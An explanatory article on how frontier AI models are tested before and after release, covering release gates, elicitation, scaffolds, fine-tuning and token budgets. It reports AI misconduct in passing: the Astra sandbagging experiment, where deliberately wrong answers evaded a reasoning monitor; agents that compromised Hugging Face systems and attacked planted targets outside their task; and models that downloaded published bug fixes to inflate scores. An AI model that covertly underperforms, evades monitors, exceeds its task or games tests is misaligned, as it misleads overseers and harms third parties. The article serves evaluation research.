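# Testing AI models once before release or repeatedly afterwards

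## What a release test decides, and what testing after release means

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release. They look for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer systems, and for bad behaviour by the model itself. A release gate is a set of tests whose result decides whether a model may be released. Testing can also continue after release, because people use a model in ways its developer never tried, and because developers and users keep changing the software around it. Most current schemes combine a release gate with later testing. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much to rely on the gate, when to test again, and who should do the checking.

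### The steps of a release gate

Release gates differ from company to company but share an outline. One of the fuller versions is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 is a worked example.

The policy covers three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route to such harm, one with no ready precedent.

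Testers first prepare a version of the model to test, which usually differs from the one the public will use. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and when it refuses, testers can't tell whether it could have helped. OpenAI's testers therefore use a variant that almost never refuses, run it at its strongest settings, and place it in their best scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work in steps). They aim to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

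The tests of dangerous ability come next, starting with automated ones. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. One has 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong, and the model earns credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model.

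More expensive tests follow where the cheap ones leave doubt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of large AI developers, describes a common progression:

- Testers compare the new model with earlier ones on standard benchmarks, which takes days. A model that clearly trails one already judged safe may need nothing more.
- If that comparison does not settle the matter, they check whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, for instance a novice's lack of laboratory skill. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
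- The most demanding method simulates a large part of an attack. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure the difference.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group considers the test scores but isn't bound by them. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four biology tests for the High level. OpenAI suspected that two of those tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, but it treated Astra as High as a precaution. Astra scored below every threshold on four newer biology tests for the Critical level. In cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical after expert testers watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into a working attack.

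A model above a threshold needs safeguards that limit harmful use, such as refusal training, filters and account checks. The developer tests these too. OpenAI's policy calls for a report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work and what risk remains. One safeguard test used attackers' prompts meant to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

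The last step is to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. OpenAI first held Astra back and then released it with restrictions. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and a committee of the board oversees it, so the company that gains from a release also decides whether it is safe enough.

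### Which parts of the system the tests cover

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot or a coding agent uses a deployed system with several layers rather than the bare model. A test of dangerous ability typically treats these layers as follows.

| Layer | What it does | In a test of dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, which make up the model itself | Present, often in a variant that rarely refuses |
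| Instructions | Text from the developer or a business customer that the model receives before the user's message | The tester's own prompts take their place |
| Filters | Separate programs that screen requests and answers | Usually off |
| Tools | Web search, code execution, access to files and other software | Whatever the tester supplies for the task |
| Routing | Software that chooses which model or setting handles a request | Fixed, normally at the strongest setting |
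| Scaffold | Software that lets the model work through a long task in steps | The best one the tester has at the time |

Tests of behaviour and of safeguards use other combinations. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests of harmful answers without the surrounding filters, to make sure that the model behaves acceptably by itself. It also left the filters out when testing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and notes that those results therefore measure one of several layers of protection. The tests for users under 18 ran with the protections for minors in place. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, examined an ordinary pre-release version, a version without refusals and two versions with safeguards.

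Testers have good reason to remove layers such as filters, because an attacker may get past a filter and testing with it on reveals little about how the model behaves without it. But the release document then combines results from several configurations, few of which match what a given customer will use. A business that connects the model to its own databases, with its own instructions and scaffold, has built a system that nobody tested before release.

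### Elicitation and the lower limit

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods. It comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Testers rewrite the prompt, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, and build a scaffold around it.

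A success in such a test is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model completes a dangerous task on fresh material, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the way to bring it out, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. A tester learns the model's highest score among the methods tried, but the risk depends on its highest score among all the methods users will discover during the model's life. If those include every method the tester tried, the tester's highest score cannot be larger than the users'. Users also keep discovering methods after the tests end. This is why OpenAI calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

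Testers can get a higher result by using tools that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. This provides some margin, though nobody can say exactly how much. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either allowing for better techniques when judging a result or giving the result an expiry date.

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63.33%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The real figure lies somewhere between the two, so a reader who saw only the first score would be falsely reassured.

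A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it would notice this by telling Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment gives no evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging reliably, which makes a low score less reassuring.

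A test can also overstate a model's ability, so a score sets a lower limit only if the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Astra earned full marks on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The AI Security Institute guards against a related error by tuning its methods on separate tasks from those it uses to score the model.

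### Re-evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting

The phrase "continuous evaluation" often runs together three activities that produce different kinds of evidence.

Re-evaluation means testing a model again after release, with the same or stronger tests, to find out what it can do with current tools and methods. The AI Security Institute periodically runs its automated tests on publicly available systems, partly to have a baseline for judging new ones. It has proposed further tests when a developer adds a significant feature or when outsiders discover a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Several companies have their own retesting rules.

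Monitoring means watching how a released model behaves and how people use it in real traffic. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external work in which its model Astra uses tools. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main argument for such monitoring, which is that some bad behaviour may appear only when a model meets situations unlike those in its training. However, traffic contains only what people have tried so far, so months of logs without incidents do not show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

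Incident reporting starts from a harm or near miss and works back to the cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information available after release into data on where a model is integrated and how much people use it, data on its use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. The last kind often has to come from outside the developer. For example, a bank that loses money to fraud knows about the loss, but the developer's logs may contain only ordinary-looking requests.

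The three can inform one another. In 2026, AI agents working through a hacking test at OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a new test from the incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original exercise and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

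### How testing before release became standard

Making a model's release depend on test results is a recent practice. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had broadly similar policies. Under such policies, the developer names dangerous abilities in advance and ties the test results to decisions about safeguards, development or release.

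Governments began testing models at about the same time. The British institute has been building its testing team since November 2023, and it soon tested several models before their release. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements cover testing before and after release.

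In June 2026, the presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

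Both kinds of testing are now in use, and the debate is over how much weight to give each. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing after release deserves more weight because no test beforehand can fully anticipate how a system will behave among real people and other software. The argument for strict testing before release is that some harms are too serious to discover through use. OpenAI, for example, tracks an ability under its framework only if the resulting harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position. It considers a release that the developer can quickly modify a reasonable way to gather evidence about risks that build up gradually, but of little help against sudden, severe harm.

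Testers have little time before a release. The British institute examined how easily Astra's reasoning could be monitored. It could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, and it warned that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough.

Under the American scheme, the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models are covered, using a classified standard that the director helps to set. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies.

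## How tools, scaffolds and further training make a released model more capable

The systems people build on a model can improve after its release test, even if its weights stay the same. A user can connect the model to a search engine, write a better scaffold for it, or train it a little further. These are post-training enhancements, meaning anything that makes a trained model more capable without repeating its main training run. The size of their effect determines how quickly a release test's result goes out of date.

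### Five kinds of enhancement and a common measure

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure this effect. They sorted enhancements into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use an external tool, such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding a solved example. Scaffolding enhancements improve the scaffold, for instance by passing information between several copies of the model. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one. Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

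Gains from different enhancements are hard to compare, because 5 points on a mathematics test and 5 points on a factual quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every gain into training compute, the computing power that a developer spends on training. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

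1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 5 points on some benchmark, and a search tool adds 15. Matching the tool's gain would take three doublings, so the tool is worth 2³ = 8 times the compute. On a benchmark where each doubling added only 3 points, the same 15-point gain would be worth 2⁵ = 32 times the compute. A huge figure can therefore mean that extra training compute does little for the task. The largest figure in the survey, more than 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions. That figure applies to following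 instructions, and the same training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results, without running experiments, and often could set only a minimum. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved performance more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives one of their estimates for each kind of enhancement.

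| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that divides up a task, keeps a memory and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
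| Solution choice | A second program rates 100 answers and submits the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on explanations written by a larger one | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

On its summary page of the same title, Epoch AI described the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% figure is typical, but one method of cleaning scientific training data cost about 10%. The figure also covers only the computing power needed to adapt the model, not labour or the higher cost of each use. A 200-fold rise in the cost of an answer would matter a great deal to a business that answers millions of questions, but it might not matter to someone who wants help with a single dangerous task.

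The individual estimates are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, and most apply to a narrow set of tasks. Multiplying them together could also overstate the combined gain. A tool worth 8 times the compute and a prompt worth 5 times may together be worth less than 40 times, because both may correct the same mistakes. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, later tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate over a model's life, but concluded that the data were insufficient. It called for experiments on how enhancements combine and for direct tests of dangerous abilities.

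The 2023 survey recommended leaving a safety margin by starting protective measures below the level of ability judged dangerous. The range of possible changes has widened since then. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, count 48 techniques for changing an existing model. A few, such as editing particular facts stored in the weights or adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs, can substantially alter its behaviour with almost no computing power.

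### The developer's training compared with outside scaffolding

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published an experiment that distinguished between what a developer adds and what outsiders can add later, which the 2023 figures do not. METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, computer administration, question answering and estimation, none of which it had used to develop its agents.

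METR first placed successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. The model straight from its main training run completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30%. METR saw a gain of about the same size when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

METR then kept the June version fixed and worked on the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

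METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to work as an agent. But METR had tried only a limited range of techniques, could train the model only through OpenAI's restricted fine-tuning service, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The 25-point jump starts from a raw model that predates GPT-4's first release, so it doesn't measure what GPT-4 gained after launch. It does suggest that if a developer decides whether to release a model by testing a half-trained version, the test could miss most of what the finished model can do.

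### Recent comparisons of scaffolds

Scaffolds have since become commercial products. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, both of which let a model work on software over many steps. Each company has optimised its product for its own models, so one might expect these products to outperform a general-purpose scaffold in a test.

In February 2026 METR tested whether Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex had longer time horizons than the same models in METR's default scaffolds. The time horizon, METR's standard measure, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for it. METR resampled the results at random many times. Claude Code came out ahead of the default scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled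 Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and the result barely changed.

Many programmers had a different impression. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in real programming work between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex. The essay criticises METR for not testing them, but a reply in the discussion pointed out that METR had tested both.

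The two observations are compatible. METR's agents work alone, while a programmer who uses Claude Code or Codex can check in, correct mistakes and redirect the work. METR saw signs of this mismatch. In some runs in Codex, GPT-5 finished its task by offering further help to a user who did not exist. A scaffold may therefore help a person and a model accomplish more together without helping the model accomplish more alone. An attacker would work with the model, so testing the model alone could miss this gain.

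Scaffolds can differ much more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Every combination solved between 38% and 50% of them. For a given model, the scaffolds were 0 to 8 points apart, and only the 8-point gap was distinguishable from chance, barely. But one model used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the scaffold Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. The number of steps was similar, so Vats and Golev attribute the gap mainly to the amount of text that OpenCode sends with each step, though differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may contribute. A tester with a fixed token budget could therefore record a failure in OpenCode on a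 task that the model would have finished in Goose.

With only one run of each combination of model and scaffold, it is hard to tell whether a gap of several points comes from the scaffold or from luck. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repair tasks, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds were smaller than 5 points.

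The largest recent gap between one model's scores in different scaffolds comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and checking. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models in the study, showed the widest gap on these questions.

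The 28-point gap is an unreliable guide to what a better scaffold adds. The simple loop had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the division of roles. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, and a planning step may help less when a model already plans for itself. Finally, the figure excludes runs affected by a technical fault at the provider. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap for Opus fell to 14 points. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, was 6 points.

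### When the choice of scaffold matters

These studies suggest that giving a model a new ability to act makes a large difference, while replacing one good scaffold with another usually does not. Toolformer's gains came from tools the model had lacked. By contrast, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and with a version a year older, each in a separate run. Each time, the number of tasks it solved, out of 45, was within one of its usual total. A strong model can often do the same job with the tools that remain.

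Technical limits are a common exception. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds that Liu and Han tested, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when it hit the maximum length for a single response and OpenCode did not. Liu and Han also cite a study in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

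A scaffold's effect also depends on the model. OpenCode, which held back the Qwen model, raised a DeepSeek model's score on the hardest tasks by 14 points compared with the simplest scaffold. Liu and Han cite another study, which found that models fine-tuned on the records of one scaffold can lose up to 29 points in a different one.

A tool can also inflate a score. Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, and in 71% of their attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were meant to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

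A release gate concerns one model, so an average over many models is of limited use. Three scaffolds that are equal on average can still be 14 points apart for the model in question, and the tester can't know in advance which is best. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to find out whether a score is fragile. A repeat run is also needed, because Liu and Han's results show that even with 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Studies that find no significant difference between scaffolds may therefore have missed a real one.

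Scaffolds also keep changing after a model is released. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source scaffolds whose makers published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then tested 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, with the model held fixed. Later versions did not solve a significantly larger share of tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. The test had only 50 tasks and could have missed modest gains, but a new scaffold version is weak evidence by itself that the model inside it has become more capable.

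All of these comparisons used programming or general office-style tasks. Programming is close to some kinds of hacking, but it is a poor substitute for laboratory biology, where access to specialised data or software might matter more than it does in fixing code.

### Fine-tuning by users

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. It can add skill and weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model. A developer can limit who fine-tunes a closed model and how, but it can't control the fine-tuning of open weights, which anyone can download, or recall the copies.

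In August 2025, OpenAI estimated how much a well-funded attacker could gain by fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and general ability remained intact. The original model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

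The altered model's cybersecurity scores barely changed. It did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, within the margin of error, and completed none of the simulated attacks on computer networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The original model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and struggling with tools. In both fields the altered versions mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time that the company had judged below its High threshold.

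Part of the improvement in biology was therefore ability that the model already had but its refusals had hidden. A release test on a variant that rarely refuses, like the one OpenAI later used for Astra, would reveal this hidden ability. The skill that further training adds is harder to anticipate. Wallace and colleagues note that they had limited training data and simple scaffolds, so a determined attacker might get further.

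Businesses can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, that researchers fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. The model refused 87.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test before the training and 57.5% afterwards. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. A hospital that checked only the medical score would not have noticed that the assistant had begun to answer requests about making illegal substances.

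Further training affects safety differently from one model to another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Safety fell in three families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but improved consistently in a fourth, UltraMedical. Test results can be unclear even for a single model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the safety test, and covering the range of settings available to the user.

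A repaired model needs its own test, just as a fine-tuned one does, because the repair can itself do damage. *SafeTune* tested several methods of adjusting the weights to restore lost refusals, and the gentler ones restored some of them with little loss of medical skill. But in one run, when researchers applied such a repair at full strength without calibrating it, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

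### Frozen weights and a changing scaffold

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that it is unsafe for a company to assume its last test of a coding agent still holds just because it has not retrained the model. (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.) They consider an agent that repeatedly revises its own work, and ask whether frozen weights guarantee that its progress will level off.

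The quality of an agent's work can be scored from 0 to 1, with B as the best score the agent can reach. If the agent starts at V₀ and improves with every round of revision, its total gain cannot exceed B − V₀, so the gains per round must eventually shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 0.60 and can reach 0.75 with its present tools has only 0.15 to gain. As it approaches 0.75, an observer would see its progress slow and might conclude that it had reached its limit.

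Suppose the agent then writes a new testing tool and keeps it for later rounds. The tool lets it check repairs that it couldn't check before, so it can now reach results up to 0.85. Progress resumes even though the weights haven't changed. If the weights allow no more than 0.90 under any scaffold, progress must eventually stop there. Frozen weights would therefore limit how far the agent can improve, but its progress toward that limit could still stall and resume.

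This conclusion rests on two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state but do not prove. The first is that rewriting a scaffold can extend what an agent can achieve while the weights stay the same. The second is that the weights ultimately limit what the agent can achieve with any scaffold the model could construct. The second assumption offers limited reassurance about a released model, because users can supply scaffolds that the model could not have constructed, or connect it to a stronger model. The argument also doesn't establish how high the limit is, so testers can't derive a safety margin from it.

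Adding more agents doesn't by itself raise the limit on what they can do. Choosing the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's limit sooner but doesn't exceed it. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried majority voting with 30 agents from one model family, and more than half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

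Their other data are consistent with the theory but cannot confirm it. When Anthropic's Sonnet model revised its solutions to programming problems, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. Some of that decline would occur anyway, because the easy problems are solved first and the hard ones remain. In 401 sessions of real software development with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one step to the next. But the same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so it may be a general feature of editing code.

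Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment that would settle whether scaffolds extend what a model can do. It would test one fixed model with four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one in which the agent can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would face the same tasks for the same number of rounds. If the model solves tasks with richer scaffolds that it never solves in many attempts with simpler ones, scaffolds extend its abilities. If the set of solvable tasks stays the same, an auditor who checks only the weights misses nothing for those scaffolds.

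Liu and Han provide the closest evidence. They tested two Qwen models on the 45 hardest tasks, looking for tasks that one scaffold reliably solved and another did not. In 12 cases, two scaffolds disagreed in both of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 of these cases and the successful scaffold changed in 7, about what chance would produce. So they found no sign that one scaffold could solve tasks that the others could not. But all three scaffolds were finished products with broadly similar capabilities, and the experiment did not test agents that build up their own tools as they work, the case that most concerns Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues.

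## How larger computing budgets change what a test finds

A model can solve more tasks with the same weights, tools and scaffold if it can use more tokens. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, and testers usually limit it by capping the tokens in each attempt. The cap keeps a test affordable and makes scores comparable. But a model that reaches the cap has to stop, and the tester records a failure even if the model was close to finishing.

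### How an agent spends its tokens

After reading its task, an agent repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. Its token budget covers everything it reads and writes, including its reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that an agent can use a larger budget in two ways. It can make one long attempt, in which it explores, checks its work and fixes mistakes. Or it can make several shorter attempts, each from the beginning, so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

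A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long attempt needs some way to manage memory. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of AISI's work on this subject, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier steps whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, and continue from the summary. Several short attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. This is easy when the task is to find a hidden string of text on a computer, but hard when it is to give medical advice.

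Whether a model does better with one long attempt or several short ones depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On difficult academic questions, the success rate rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. On software and mathematics tasks, it rose by only 3 to 6 points. The three newest models in the study did worse on mathematics with ten short attempts than with one long one.

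Longer tasks also take more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew with time roughly as a power law, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs ten times as many tokens with an exponent of 1 and about five times as many with an exponent of 0.7. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that much of this increase comes from the larger amount of work in a longer task.

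A fixed cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. With a million tokens, an agent can make a full attempt at most tasks that take a person a few minutes, but it will probably run out partway through one that takes a person a day. The tester then can't tell whether the agent could have finished the task with more tokens.

The link between human time and tokens is loose, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time. The models' success rate fell exponentially as the puzzles took people longer to solve, so unreliability limited the models more than the number of tokens each success required.

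### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI published its first results in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. It worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each compared models from November 2025 with earlier ones on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both found that the newer models made better use of a large budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed those successes.

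The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. Each further gain therefore takes more additional tokens than the last, because going from 1 to 2 million takes 1 million more and going from 25 to 50 million takes 25 million more. AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

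McFadyen and colleagues then extended the work beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks, and added AISI's existing data on hacking. Every model used the same simple scaffold and attempted each task ten times. In each attempt, it could revise and resubmit its answer. In half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level typical of published tests.

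| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
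| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small software gains in the table start from budgets that were already large. At smaller budgets the gains were much larger, and AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Software tests that use the largest published budgets would therefore miss little, but a tester who stops at a million tokens would miss a lot. The mathematics figure is less certain because it rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

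The Last Ones, one of AISI's longer hacking tests, shows that a token cap can completely hide an ability. The test simulates an attack on a company's network. An agent must complete 32 steps, including finding a way in, stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally copying data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A pre-release test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with a larger budget.

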